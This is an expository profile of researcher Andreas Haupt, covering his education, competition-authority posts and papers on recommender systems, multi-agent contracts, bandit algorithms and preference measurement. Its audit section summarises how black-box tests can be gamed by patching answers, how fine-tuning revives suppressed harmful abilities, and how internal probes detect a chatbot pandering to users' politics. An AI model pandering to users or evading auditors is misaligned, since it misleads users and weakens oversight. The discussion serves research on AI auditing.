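# Andreas Haupt: from mathematics and economics to research on AI and human preferences

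## Education, teaching and regulatory work up to the MIT doctorate

Andreas (Andy) Haupt is an economist and computer scientist who studies how institutions and algorithms learn what people want. For example, an auctioneer may need to find out what each bidder is willing to pay, and a video app has to predict which clip a viewer will enjoy next. Both depend on asking people or inferring their preferences from behaviour, and people sometimes have reasons to answer or behave misleadingly. On a Stanford HAI profile page from the last year of the doctorate, *Andreas Alexander Haupt*, Haupt described the subject as "Economic institutions that try to learn what participants want" and how large-scale estimation affects their design. According to a more recent profile from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *Andreas Alexander Haupt*, Haupt is now a fellow-in-residence at Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy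 that funds research, and holds fellowships at the Stanford lab and the Harvard Kennedy School.

*Personalization* means using data about a user's past behaviour to choose what that user sees. In the abstract of the doctoral thesis *The Economic Engineering of Personalized Experiences*, Haupt (2025) gives search, e-commerce, streaming and social media as examples, and notes that personalization affects how people spend their time and money. In *The Economics of Algorithmic Personalization*, Agrawal, Athey and colleagues (2026) studied an educational technology platform and found that the gains from personalization came mostly in a user's first weeks. After that, users had used up the content that suited them best, and the shortage of content seemed to matter more than the quality of the algorithm.

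*Preference elicitation* means finding out what people want, either from their statements, as in a survey, or from their choices, as in a viewing history. Both kinds of evidence can mislead.

*Mechanism design* is the branch of economics that designs rules so that self-interested participants produce a good outcome. The textbook example is the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose an item is worth *v* to a bidder and the highest rival bid is *m*. Bidding exactly *v* wins whenever *m* is below *v*, for a gain of *v* − *m*. A higher bid changes the result only when *m* lies between *v* and that bid, and then the bidder wins at a loss. A lower bid changes the result only when the bidder loses an item they could have bought for less than *v*. Bidding *v* is therefore the best strategy whatever the others do, and the auctioneer learns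 how much bidders value the item without having to trust them.

*Voluntary Carbon Market Design* (2023), written with Nicole Immorlica and Brendan Lucier, is among the papers Haupt selects from the doctoral years in *Curriculum Vitæ*. In their model, a certifier offers a menu of methods for checking the quality of carbon removal projects. Developers choose a project and a method, and a competitive market then sets the price of the certificates. The best menu depends on the certifier's goal. A certifier who wants to maximize the gains from trade should offer every possible method at cost, because adding a certificate always helps. This result fails if the certifier wants to reduce emissions and that goal conflicts with maximizing the gains from trade. The menu then has to follow an ordering that matches the goal, and adding a certificate that breaks the ordering makes the outcome worse.

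*Reinforcement learning*, a method from computer science, trains a system by rewarding the results of its actions. A recommendation system might treat the number of seconds a viewer stays on a clip as its reward, and show more clips of the kind that earned a high one. It measures only viewing time, not enjoyment. *AI alignment*, making AI systems pursue what people intend and value, is hard partly because a system can get very good at earning a reward that is a poor measure of what anybody wanted. Mechanism designers usually worry that people will misreport their wishes, and alignment researchers also worry that the machine could end up with the wrong goal even if everyone is honest.

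### Bonn, Frankfurt and Groß-Gerau

Haupt earned a bachelor's degree in 2014 and a master's in 2017, both in mathematics from the University of Bonn. He also earned a master's in economics with distinction from Bonn in 2018 and a bachelor's in computer science from Goethe University Frankfurt in 2019. He held a full scholarship from the Villigst Foundation from 2012 to 2017.

From 2017 to 2019, overlapping with the last two degrees, Haupt was a fellow of Teach First Deutschland in Groß-Gerau, a town south-west of Frankfurt. Haupt's subjects were mathematics and computer science, according to a biography in Foresight Institute's *Andreas Haupt*. Teach First is a non-profit organisation that places university graduates in schools for two years. Its fellows support pupils in lessons and in other ways, to help them overcome disadvantages that come from their social background (Kallmeier, 2018,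 *Committed to Educational Equity*). German regulations kept fellows out of full-time teaching positions, according to Teach For All, the international network to which the organisation belongs.

Haupt continued teaching in the first months at MIT. Haupt's early home page had a category for posts with lesson plans and classroom tools, and included an essay for a six-session school class on why the world had not yet solved climate change. The pandemic stopped the class.

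The same home page describes an early version of Haupt's research interests, which were platform markets and mechanisms in which information is either the good for sale or the obstacle. One post describes a rider trying to get home from a pond outside the city, who waits more than an hour for a Lyft while an Uber driver may be nearby without anyone knowing. Haupt wrote that only 9% of Americans who regularly use ride-hailing apps regularly use more than one. Each company has information about its own riders and drivers, but a good match may require information from both companies.

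### The doctorate at MIT

Haupt entered MIT in 2019, with a Presidential Fellowship for the first year, and earned a Ph.D. in Engineering-Economic Systems. That looks more like the name of one student's field than of a department or standing programme. In its commencement programme, MIT (2025) listed six doctorates under the Schwarzman College of Computing, five in Social and Engineering Systems and only Haupt's in Engineering-Economic Systems. Haupt's thesis belongs to the Institute for Data, Systems, and Society, a part of MIT that combines statistics and computing with social science. MIT's catalogue entry, *Institute for Data, Systems, and Society*, lists Social and Engineering Systems as the institute's only doctorate, though the catalogue is recent and the arrangements may have been different in 2019.

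The neighbouring programme gives some idea of the setting. Its students take courses in information and decision science, in social science and in a problem domain such as energy, finance or health care. They also pass a written and an oral examination, work as teaching trainees and write a thesis. MIT expects this to take between four and a half and six years, and Haupt's own doctorate took about five and a half.

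Haupt was also a member of MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL) and led its AI Ethics Reading Group. CSAIL Alliances' *Student and Postdoctoral Profile Book*, which introduces the laboratory's students to companies, lists Haupt's research areas as "Mechanism Design for Value Alignment" and reinforcement learning among several agents. The entry describes a plan to study how platforms that learn while operating affect "who gets, consumes, and likes what".

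Haupt's thesis is dated February 2025, and the commencement programme is consistent with that date. Older pages still give 2024, the year Haupt expected to finish.

### Four advisers

The economists Alessandro Bonatti and Eric Maskin and the computer scientists Dylan Hadfield-Menell and David Parkes advised the thesis.

Maskin, of Harvard, shared the 2007 Nobel Memorial Prize in economics with Leonid Hurwicz and Roger Myerson for laying the foundations of mechanism design. His best-known result concerns which goals a designer can reach. He studied rules that pick an outcome based on everybody's preferences, and proved that incentives can make such a rule work in Nash equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing their own behaviour alone, only if the rule meets a certain condition. If the rule picks *a*, it must still pick *a* after any change in preferences that does not move *a* behind another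 outcome in anyone's ranking. With three or more participants, a rule that meets this condition can work if it also picks any outcome that everyone, or everyone but one person, ranks first.

Bonatti, of MIT's Sloan School of Management, works on the economics of information, particularly how firms price and sell data. The value of data to a buyer depends on what the buyer already believes. The seller cannot see those beliefs, so it has to design a menu from which different buyers will choose differently. Bonatti analyzed this problem with Dirk Bergemann and Alex Smolin in *The Design and Price of Information* (2018), and the three wrote a 2021 paper with Haupt on when add-on pricing is the best choice for a seller.

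Parkes, of Harvard, designs markets that computers can run. In a combinatorial auction, for example, people bid on bundles of items, because a landing slot at one airport may be worth little without a slot at another. With 20 items there are 1,048,575 possible bundles, and no bidder will value them all. Parkes developed auctions that proceed in rounds, in which bidders report only the values that might still affect the result. This is preference elicitation in a literal sense, and it takes into account the effort of answering.

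Hadfield-Menell, of MIT, is the alignment researcher of the four. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, models a person and a robot as players in a game. Both try to maximize the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. The robot therefore has to learn from what the person does, and the person has a reason to act in ways that teach the robot, even when another action would get more done immediately. In a later paper, the same researchers showed that a robot that is unsure of its goal may let a person switch it off, because the person's decision to do so is evidence about what the person wants.

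Foresight Institute describes the committee as "evenly split between Economics and Computer Science" without giving a reason. The split may reflect the aims of Haupt's thesis, in which he set out to study both the design of personalization algorithms and the economic consequences of using them. Computer scientists can assess whether an algorithm learns what its designer intended, while economists study whether users then change their behaviour and who ends up better or worse off. The division was not very sharp in practice, since Parkes works on auctions and Hadfield-Menell's model of the robot uses game theory.

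The CSAIL profile book lists Hadfield-Menell as Haupt's "Primary CSAIL Advisor", but this is probably weak evidence that Hadfield-Menell was the main supervisor, because none of the other three committee members was at CSAIL. Bonatti was at the business school, and Maskin and Parkes were at another university. The publications do not point to a single mentor either. Of the five papers that Haupt selects in the CV, one was written with Hadfield-Menell, one with Bonatti, and three with people outside the committee.

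### The European Commission and the Federal Trade Commission

Haupt twice left the university to work for a competition authority, first in spring 2021 as a trainee at the European Commission's Directorate-General for Competition in Brussels. Haupt's unit, C.6, dealt with data markets and e-commerce. The directorate enforces European Union competition law by investigating cartels and abuses of dominant positions and by reviewing mergers. Its work on platforms often concerns how they rank results. In 2017, for example, the Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for giving its own comparison-shopping service a more prominent place in search results than its rivals.

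Cases like that take years, and by the time Haupt arrived the Commission had proposed a different approach, the Digital Markets Act, which became law in 2022. The Act sets obligations in advance for the largest platforms, including a ban on favouring their own services in rankings and limits on combining personal data from different services without consent. Stanford HAI's later biography, *Andy Haupt*, describes the Brussels post as a contribution to the EU's antitrust team for platform regulation.

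The second post was a fellowship at the US Federal Trade Commission in Washington in summer 2023. The FTC enforces both competition law and consumer protection law, which bans unfair or deceptive practices, so it can act against a platform for how it treats its users as well as its rivals. In June 2023 it sued Amazon, alleging that the company had signed people up for Prime without their consent and made it hard to cancel. A sign-up is normally decent evidence that someone wants a service, but the FTC was in effect alleging that the design of Amazon's pages had made that evidence unreliable. Amazon agreed in 2025 to pay $2.5 billion to settle.

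Both posts were short, and Haupt's published biographies do not name any case at either authority or connect Haupt with the Google or Amazon cases. German American Conference's *Andreas Haupt* (2023) and the CSAIL profile also list earlier work at the German national parliament, but neither gives a date and the CV omits it.

Haupt's research covers some of the same subjects as the work of the two authorities. The CSAIL profile lists among Haupt's topics the effect of "preferencing policies" on competition, which presumably means rules about platforms that favour their own products. The 2023 conference biography gives the theme as "algorithmic accountability in economic contexts" and the aim as improving how algorithms interact with their users.

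## Research with Dylan Hadfield-Menell on users, agents and audits

Haupt wrote three papers with Hadfield-Menell, the alignment researcher among Haupt's thesis advisers. The papers first appeared between 2022 and 2024 and cover cooperation between selfish artificial agents, people who know that an algorithm is learning from them, and how much of an AI system outsiders need to see to judge it.

### Formal contracts between artificial agents

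Agents that each learn to maximize their own reward can all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The standard example of this kind of social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two agents get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each agent gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1.

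In *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022), Phillip Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell proposed letting the agents sign *formal contracts*, binding agreements to transfer reward under stated conditions. If the two agents agree that a lone defector must transfer a reward of 2 to the cooperator, one agent's payoffs change as follows.

| | Other agent cooperates | Other agent defects |
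|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, no contract | 3 | 0 |
| Defect, no contract | 4 | 1 |
| Cooperate, with contract | 3 | 2 |
| Defect, with contract | 2 | 1 |

Cooperating is now better in both columns. Any payment above 1 would have the same effect. The contract costs nothing because neither agent defects, so neither has to pay.

The general version adds a stage before the game. One agent proposes a contract and the others accept or reject it. If they all accept, the contract moves reward between the agents at each step according to what has happened, without changing the total. If anyone rejects it, the agents play the original game.

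The main theorem is that every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the enlarged game is socially optimal, meaning that it maximizes the agents' total reward. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, no agent could gain by changing its plan from any point in the game onward, including points that play never reaches. The reasoning is close to that of a take-it-or-leave-it offer, where the proposer's best offer never wastes reward. If a contract would produce a total of 5 when 6 was possible, the proposer could instead offer one that produces 6 by fining anyone who departs from the best joint plan, give the others slightly more than before, and keep the rest.

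The theorem requires that all agents can observe the full state of the game, that the available contracts are rich enough to describe the best joint plan and punish departures from it, and that transfers are binding. It concerns only the total, and the proposer can keep nearly all of the gains. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the proposer could add a flat fee of 2 to the contract. Both agents would still cooperate, but the proposer would get 5 and the other agent would get 1, which is what the other agent would have got without a contract.

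The journal version, *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2024), added Mehul Damani as an author and relaxed the first two conditions. Haupt and his colleagues showed that a richer set of contracts leads to higher welfare even when agents see only part of the state. In practice, a larger set is also harder to search, so a designer has to weigh the better contracts it contains against the time agents need to find them.

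Learning adds a problem that the theorem does not cover. An untrained agent does not know how it or anyone else would behave under a given contract, so it may reject a good contract and never find out that it was good. The journal version addresses this with a method called Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning. The agents first learn how to act under many different contracts, and only then learn which ones to propose and accept.

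The experiments covered single-move games such as the prisoner's dilemma and longer simulations of traffic, pollution and shared resources. In the shared-resource game, agents collect apples that grow back more slowly when few are left nearby, so greedy agents use up the supply. In the pollution game, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and cleaning earns no reward. A contract can take reward from an agent that picks in a sparse patch, or give reward to one that cleans. The baselines included agents trained separately without contracts, a single controller trained to maximize the total reward, and "gifting", in which agents can hand reward to each other without conditions. A selfish agent has little reason to make such gifts, because it gets no promise in return. The 2022 paper reports that standard reinforcement learning methods found socially optimal behaviour once contracts were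 available.

The researchers chose the form of the contracts in these simulations and knew which behaviour was causing the trouble, so the agents mostly had to agree on a price. That is much easier than working out what a contract should be about in an unfamiliar setting.

It is also unclear who would enforce such contracts outside a simulation. In the experiments, the software that computes the rewards also makes the transfers, so no agent can withhold one. With two delivery robots owned by different companies, somebody would have to record what each robot did, settle disputes about the record, and collect what was owed. A platform on which both agents trade could do this by holding deposits, and a court could do it if the contract bound the owners. In either case the payment would be in money, so the robots would have to be designed to take their owners' money into account. The written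 terms would also have gaps, and a selfish agent could exploit a contract that treats two situations alike when they call for different behaviour.

The enforcer would also need to check how a contract affects people outside the game, because the theorem covers only the rewards of the agents in it. For example, two pricing algorithms could use a contract to keep prices high. The result would be "socially optimal" for the sellers, but they would be acting as a cartel against their customers, and a competition authority would want to ban the contract.

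Christoffersen's thesis, *Mitigating Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Formal Contracting*, which Hadfield-Menell advised, develops the same idea.

### Users who train their own recommendations

Recommendation systems usually assume that users like what they consume. Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata questioned that assumption in *Recommending to Strategic Users* (2023). Here, a *strategic user* is one who chooses content partly to influence later recommendations. Chara Podimata, then at UC Berkeley and MIT, works on learning from people who have reasons to shape their own data.

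The researchers first surveyed TikTok users on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small tasks for pay. They collected 100 complete responses from the United States in December 2022 and January 2023. Nearly 60% of respondents said they did something to curate their feed. Of all respondents, 21% made sure to consume the kind of content they wanted more of, and 17% used explicit signals such as likes and follows. One respondent described interacting with the right type of content "even if I don't really love the content of that specific video". Others hid an interest. One was curious about religion but did not want it on TikTok, and another worked in retail and avoided videos about it.

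The survey also asked what people would do in a private mode that recorded nothing. Of the coded answers, 59 said nothing would change, 14 of them because they wanted to keep their personalized feed. Another 28 said they would watch more widely, including things they found embarrassing or did not want clogging up their feed. When asked how they would get the algorithm to show less make-up content, most people chose football or weightlifting videos. More than half explained their choices in such scenarios by gender associations. People seem to expect the algorithm to stereotype them, and they use those stereotypes to influence what it shows.

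The survey relied on self-reports from a small sample. Almost all respondents were over 30, making them older than TikTok's audience, and more than 80% were white. The researchers avoided the word "strategize" and ran pilots to make the questions less leading, but the question about curation followed several others that had prompted respondents to think about what information the algorithm had. Someone who answered yes may curate once a month, or may only remember having done it. The survey does not show how often people curate or whether it works.

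The model has three phases. In the first, the platform commits to a rule that turns a viewing history into a recommendation. The second is the *cold start*, when the system knows little about a new user. The platform shows a mixture of content, and the user decides how much of each type to consume. The platform sees only the resulting counts, which are partly random. In the last phase, the platform applies its rule and the user receives the recommendation.

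In this model, the user and the platform both want the user to enjoy the content. Users still have a reason to distort their behaviour, because the platform does not know what they like and has to guess from a few noisy observations. A user who likes both cooking and football, but would rather have a feed full of cooking, may skip the football to make the guess easier. The user gives up some enjoyment now for a better feed later. Haupt and colleagues proved that if the future matters enough, honest consumption is not an equilibrium against a platform that takes behaviour at face value. The proof assumes that the platform serves at least two types of content, that no user is indifferent between them, and that every user likes some but not all of the content of each type.

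The paper connects this to Hadfield-Menell's earlier game in which a person teaches a robot. But with many users, the platform interprets each person's behaviour in light of everybody else's.

The main example has two groups of users and three types of content. Majority users like all majority content, 90% of mainstream content, and no minority content. Minority users like 90% of mainstream content, 90% of minority content, and no majority content. (The 90% comes from setting the paper's parameter ε to 0.1.) Users gain 1 from consuming something they like and lose 1 from consuming something they dislike. During the cold start, they see the three types equally often. The recommendation phase that follows counts twice as much. In that phase, the platform recommends minority content to anyone who has consumed some of it or has consumed nothing, and majority content to everyone else.

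A minority user who consumes exactly what they like can expect 0.3 from mainstream content and 0.3 from minority content during the cold start. They will look like a majority user if they happen to consume something mainstream and nothing from the minority category. The number of items consumed follows a Poisson distribution, so the chance of this is e^(−0.3) × (1 − e^(−0.3)), or about 19%. The recommendation phase is then worth 2 × 0.9 × 0.81, or about 1.45, and the total is 2.05.

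If the same user skips mainstream content, they lose 0.3 in the cold start, but the platform always classifies them correctly. Their total is 0.3 + 1.8 = 2.10, so skipping is worth it.

In the equilibrium printed in the paper, minority users also consume minority content that they do not like, which gives 2.07. That is better than honesty but worse than just skipping the mainstream, because users who have avoided both mainstream and majority content are already certain to get minority recommendations, and the extra consumption only makes them worse off. The example therefore supports the claim that minorities may avoid mainstream content, but not the claim that they act out a stereotype by watching things they dislike, and the printed plan is not an exact equilibrium. The majority's plan is slightly off too, since those users would gain about 0.001 by watching a little more mainstream content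 than they like. The formula for the minority's size also has a sign error, which makes the minority 57% of users instead of 43%.

The result also depends on the length of the cold start. An honest minority user in this example consumes only 0.6 items on average before the platform decides. If the cold start were three times as long and the platform kept the same rule, honesty would give 3.17 and skipping the mainstream 2.70. Skipping would be better again only if the recommendation phase counted just over four times as much, instead of twice as much. That may well be realistic for an app people use for years, but the model leaves out that a real platform keeps learning throughout.

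Distortion can hurt the people who engage in it. Haupt and colleagues argue that, with two groups, each user would do at least as well if the other members of their group behaved honestly, because the distortions make the group look more extreme than it is. In the example, if the platform recommended mainstream content to everyone, nobody would need to distort anything, and minority users would get 2.40 and majority users 2.43. Under the personalized rule, even the best plan gives minority users only 2.10, and majority users get about 1.57. But the platform cannot discover this better solution from its data, because minority users appear there to dislike the mainstream.

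The paper suggests three interventions. The first is to give minorities extra weight when the system estimates who its users are, much like duplicating a small group's examples in a training set. Minority users then don't have to distort their choices as much to get the right recommendations, but the system will misclassify more of the majority. The second is an automatic incognito mode, in which the platform announces that it will ignore certain consumption, such as of content that everyone likes. Users can then enjoy mainstream videos without worrying about how this affects their recommendations, but the platform has less evidence and may recommend worse content later. The third is to change what the platform shows in the cold start, replacing some content with items that people like more or that distinguish the groups better. These two aims often conflict. In the example, mainstream content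 is popular with both groups, so watching it reveals little about which group a user belongs to.

The incognito mode is probably the most practical of these, but the general argument for it is weak. According to the proof, restricting what the platform can do never creates new equilibria. This is not true of games in general, because removing one of a player's options can remove their reason to abandon a bad outcome. Whether ignoring data helps depends on the case.

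A later experiment tested whether people do what they said they do in the survey. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), Cen and co-authors built a music player and told participants different things about how its recommendation algorithm learned. Participants who heard that it mainly used likes and dislikes pressed those buttons 1.9 times as often as participants who heard that it mainly used listening time. Because the explanation of the algorithm changed while the task stayed the same, this is much better evidence than asking people about their habits. Participants may have just been doing what they thought the researchers wanted, but CloudResearch's *How Users Strategize to Influence Recommendation Algorithms*, which appears to describe the same experiment, counters that they also changed behaviour that the instructions had not always mentioned. In a survey afterwards,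 nearly half said that they strategize on real platforms, not far below the figure for TikTok.

The experiment confirmed the model's basic assumption, that people adapt to what they believe about an algorithm, but it did not test the prediction about minorities. Real users rarely get an accurate explanation of the algorithm, so they act on guesses, which researchers call folk theories. They may also have motives that the model leaves out. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) describes earlier research on TikTok users who followed and shared creators partly to change what other people saw and so resist the suppression of marginalized identities.

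Some of Haupt's later work, including *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion* (2025), studies noise in the signals used to measure preferences.

### What an auditor needs to see

An *AI audit* is an outside examination of an AI system against a stated standard. The auditor can be in much the same position as the recommendation platform, seeing only behaviour that the subject may have reasons to manage. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued that auditors who can only send inputs to a system and read the outputs will miss too much. Haupt is seventh of the paper's 21 authors and Hadfield-Menell is last, so it is weaker evidence of Haupt's own views than the other two papers.

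The paper distinguishes five kinds of access.

| Access | What the auditor can use | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Finding failures by trial |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an output | A better-guided search for failures |
| White-box | The model's weights and internal activity, and the ability to train it further | Stronger attacks, study of what the model represents, tests for hidden abilities |
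| De facto white-box | The same analyses run through an interface, without copying the weights | Most of the above, with less risk of a leak |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documentation, internal test results, deployment details | Tracing problems to the developer's decisions |

A black-box test can prove that a failure exists by producing it, but it cannot prove that there are none, because nobody can try every input. A developer who knows the test can also correct the answers it covers without fixing the underlying problem.

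White-box access lets an auditor compute how a small change to the input would affect the output, and use that to search for inputs that break the system. These inputs often look like gibberish, and a person typing in questions would be unlikely to find them. The auditor can also train the model a little further. Developers' training often suppresses a harmful ability without removing it, and training on a small number of harmful examples can bring it back. That matters most if the weights might leak or if customers can retrain the model.

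White-box access may also provide some evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. With black-box access, the auditor can only collect conversations and look for pandering, but white-box access also lets them test whether a classifier can tell from the model's internal activity if the user said they were liberal or conservative. If no classifier can, the model is unlikely to be adjusting its answers on that basis. This depends on the classifier being good enough, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect.

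Outside-the-box access gives auditors other kinds of evidence, such as training data and internal test results. Researchers have found hateful and child-abuse-related material in widely used training datasets by examining the data directly. Auditors can use internal test results to learn whether a developer knew about a problem and what it did next, which matters if the audit is meant to hold the developer accountable.

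The obvious objection is that a model could leak, which could cost its developer a fortune and give dangerous capabilities to anyone who wanted them. Casper and colleagues propose three kinds of safeguard. Auditors can work through an interface that runs their analyses on the developer's servers, perhaps after preparing them on a mock version of the model. They can work on site in a secure room, as nuclear inspectors do. The law can also require them to maintain confidentiality and independence, as it does for financial auditors. Casper and colleagues add that employees, who already have this kind of access, may be the greater risk because competitors regularly try to hire them.

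That answer is good in principle but less complete on the engineering. According to the paper, nobody has yet worked out how to build an interface that is flexible, comprehensive and secure at once. Some harmless-looking requests could let an auditor reconstruct the weights, so someone would have to rule on disputed requests.

In mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a practising auditor rejects each of the paper's five criticisms of black-box methods as a reason to want more access. The auditor argues that an audit should find out whether a system treats people badly, and that explaining or repairing the fault is somebody else's job. An auditor who also sold repairs would have a conflict of interest. Auditors also don't have to invent test cases, because they can use historical data on how the system treated actual people.

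This is convincing for a system that has already made thousands of similar decisions, such as one that allocates medical care. It works less well for a general-purpose model before release, which has no history and whose worst failure may be a rare response to an untried input. Historical records are arguably also a form of outside-the-box access, since an auditor who could only query the system would not have them. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a position between the two. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because the results describe the actual system, and leaves open when an auditor needs more.

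When Casper and colleagues wrote in January 2024, the publicly known outside audits of leading models had used black-box access and limited documentation. They warned that developers have strong incentives to restrict access unless the law requires it. The European Union's AI Act, adopted later that year, partly provides such a requirement by allowing the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, itself or through independent experts, and to request access to them, including their source code, through an interface or other technical means. The Act set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could enforce its rules for these models. It does not give the same right to independent auditors in general, who still depend on what a developer agrees to show them.

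## The dissertation on noisy feedback and privacy

Haupt's thesis, *The Economic Engineering of Personalized Experiences*, has three main chapters and two short ones. The first two main chapters are about systems that learn badly from noisy evidence, even when no user is trying to influence them. The third is about procedures that collect more information about people than they need.

### Learning from noisy rewards

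A system that learns by trial and error must divide its choices between the option that has done best so far and options it knows less about. One widely used method, ε-Greedy, picks the option with the highest average payoff in each round, except that with a small probability ε it picks at random. In joint work with Aroon Narayanan, also at MIT, Haupt found that this method comes to avoid options with variable payoffs, although nobody designed it to.

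*Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms* (Haupt and Narayanan, 2022) uses the example of two levers. Lever A always gives a reward of 0, and lever B gives 1 or −1 with equal probability. Both average 0, so an algorithm that chooses by average reward alone should favor neither.

Suppose ε is 10% and the first pull of B pays −1. B's average is now below A's, so the algorithm pulls B only when a random pick lands on B, which happens in 5% of rounds. The next pull of B comes 20 rounds later on average. If the first pull had paid 1, the algorithm would have pulled B in 95% of rounds, and any low payoffs would have shown up quickly. The algorithm therefore corrects an overestimate of B much faster than an underestimate, and at any given moment its estimate of B is probably too low. If ε stays at 10%, it ends up pulling B in only about 22% of rounds.

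Designers often reduce ε over time, which makes the effect stronger. Haupt and Narayanan proved that if ε shrinks to zero, but slowly enough that the algorithm never stops exploring, the probability of choosing A approaches one. Their theorem requires the safe option to have no variation and the other options' payoffs to be symmetric around their averages. In simulations without a completely safe option, the algorithm still chose less variable options more often, but not exclusively.

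The operator loses nothing from this bias when the two options are equally good. But the bias can last a long time even when the risky option is better. In one simulation, the safe option gave a reward of 0 and the risky one gave between −1 and 1.2, or 0.1 on average. The algorithm still neglected the risky option for many rounds before learning that it was better.

Payoffs can vary because the system measures them badly or because people differ. If every viewer rates one video 3 out of 5, while half rate another 1 and half rate it 5, both average 3, but the second video's payoff is noisier. Haupt concludes in the thesis that algorithms of this kind favour "measurability and homogeneity". Haupt and Narayanan also worry about credit. A lender that turns someone down doesn't learn whether they would have repaid, so a few early defaults in a group with variable repayment could lead it to reject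 the whole group. However, they have no lending data, and their model leaves out everything a lender knows about individual borrowers, so how much this harms real credit decisions remains an open question.

They propose two corrections. The first divides each payoff by the square root of the algorithm's current probability of choosing that option. In the example, this multiplies a payoff from B by about 4.5 when B is behind and by almost exactly 1 when it is ahead. The algorithm's estimate then moves in rare, large steps in the first case and frequent, small steps in the second, and the two balance out. Dividing by the probability itself would give an unbiased estimate of the payoff, but in simulations it made the algorithm prefer risk.

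The proof for this correction covers only two options that both average zero, one of which never varies. It also requires exploration to fall more slowly than 1/√t, where t is the number of rounds. (The theorem omits a minus sign here, but the appendix has it.) In simulations, the correction failed when exploration fell faster or when the researchers added a third, worse option.

The second correction gives each option a bonus of ρ√(log t / N), where N is the number of times the algorithm has tried it and ρ scales the bonus. With ρ = 2, after t = 1,000 rounds, an option tried 10 times gets a bonus of 1.66 and one tried 990 times gets 0.17, so B would be tried again even if it had averaged −1. This correction is the more useful of the two because it works for any number of equally good options if ρ is large enough. However, the algorithm also spends more time on options that really are worse,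 which in lending means making more bad loans.

### Preference measurement error

In the thesis's third chapter, *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion*, Haupt analyzes the effects of *preference measurement error*, the gap between what a user wants and what a system infers from noisy signals. A system that knew which viewers would love a divisive video could show it to them, but a system with this error can tell viewers apart only imperfectly.

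The model has two groups of users and two kinds of content. Each user gets a payoff of 1 from the content their group prefers and 0 from the other. The platform wants users to be happy and knows how large the groups are, but it sees only a noisy signal of which group a user belongs to. It recommends the content that a user with that signal is more likely to prefer.

With no restriction on the noise, minority content can get any share of recommendations from zero to twice the minority's share of the population. If 30 of 100 users are in the minority and the signal is useless, the best the platform can do is give everyone majority content. If the signal instead flags all 30 minority users and 30 of the 70 majority users, a flagged user is equally likely to belong to either group, so the platform may as well show minority content to all 60. All the minority users then get the content they want,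 but only 40 of the 70 majority users do.

The "persuasion" in the title refers to a well-known model by Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow, in which a prosecutor designs an investigation to get as many convictions as possible from a rational judge. The mathematics is the same in Haupt's model, with minority users in place of guilty defendants, but nobody chooses the noise to persuade the platform.

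Haupt also considers symmetric noise, where each signal has a mirror image that the majority sends as often as the minority sends the original. The paper's main theorem states that minority content then gets at most the minority's share of the population, and the thesis abstract makes the same claim. The claim is false in general. Suppose 300 of 1,000 users are in the minority, and the platform gets a label for each user, minority or majority, that is correct 75% of the time for both groups. Then 225 minority users and 175 majority users get the minority label. Most of these 400 users are in the minority, so the platform should show all of them minority content, which then has a share of 40%, not 30%. The proof fails at a step where an inequality is reversed. The correct upper limit for a minority of size α is 2α(1 − α), or 42% here. Symmetric noise does imply a weaker result, that minority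 users are never more likely than majority users to get what they prefer.

The theorem's conclusion is also correct for the paper's main example, in which the noise follows a normal distribution. Let the minority's signals average 0 and the majority's average 1, with the same standard deviation κ in both groups. The platform shows minority content to users whose signal is below

x* = ½ + κ² ln(α / (1 − α)).

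With a 30% minority, the logarithm is −0.85, so the cut-off is 0.29 when κ is 0.5 and −0.35 when κ is 1. When κ is 1, even a user whose signal is exactly average for the minority gets majority content. Because the signal comes in degrees, the platform can require stronger evidence before recommending the less popular content, which it could not do with a simple label.

| Noise (κ) | Share of minority content | Minority users well matched | Majority users well matched |
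|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 72% | 92% |
| 1 | 17% | 36% | 91% |
| 2 | 4% | 7% | 97% |

(These figures follow from the cut-off. The paper's formula for the share halves the logarithm by mistake and would give 31% and 28% for the two middle rows.)

The minority suffers most of the harm from the noise, although the platform treats every user's happiness as equally important. A platform could instead give minority content its full 30%. With κ = 1, that would raise the proportion of minority users who are well matched from 36% to 55% and lower the majority's from 91% to 81%. Overall, 73% of users would be well matched instead of 75%. That decrease seems small, but a platform that maximizes total satisfaction would still not make the change.

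The model is much simpler than a real platform. Real users have many overlapping tastes, and a platform makes thousands of recommendations to each of them and can learn from the responses. It can also reduce noise by experimenting or asking questions, whereas the noise in the model is fixed. Creators may stop making minority content if few people see it, which would leave the minority worse off than in the table. And a platform that earns money from advertising may favor content that keeps people watching over content they would choose on reflection. Assuming a benevolent platform is still useful, because it shows that minorities can be badly served even without a conflict of interest.

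Symmetry is also a strong assumption. Haupt's TikTok survey suggested that some users deliberately try to make their tastes clear. If minority users do this more, their signals will be more accurate than the majority's.

### Contextual privacy

More accurate signals require more information about people, and the thesis's fifth chapter is about how much a procedure needs. *Contextual privacy* is the requirement that a procedure collect only the private information needed to compute its outcome. Haupt developed the idea with Zoë Hitzig, an economist then at Harvard. On their conference poster, *Contextual Privacy*, Haupt and Hitzig (2022) write that a mechanism qualifies "if it only elicits what it needs to know".

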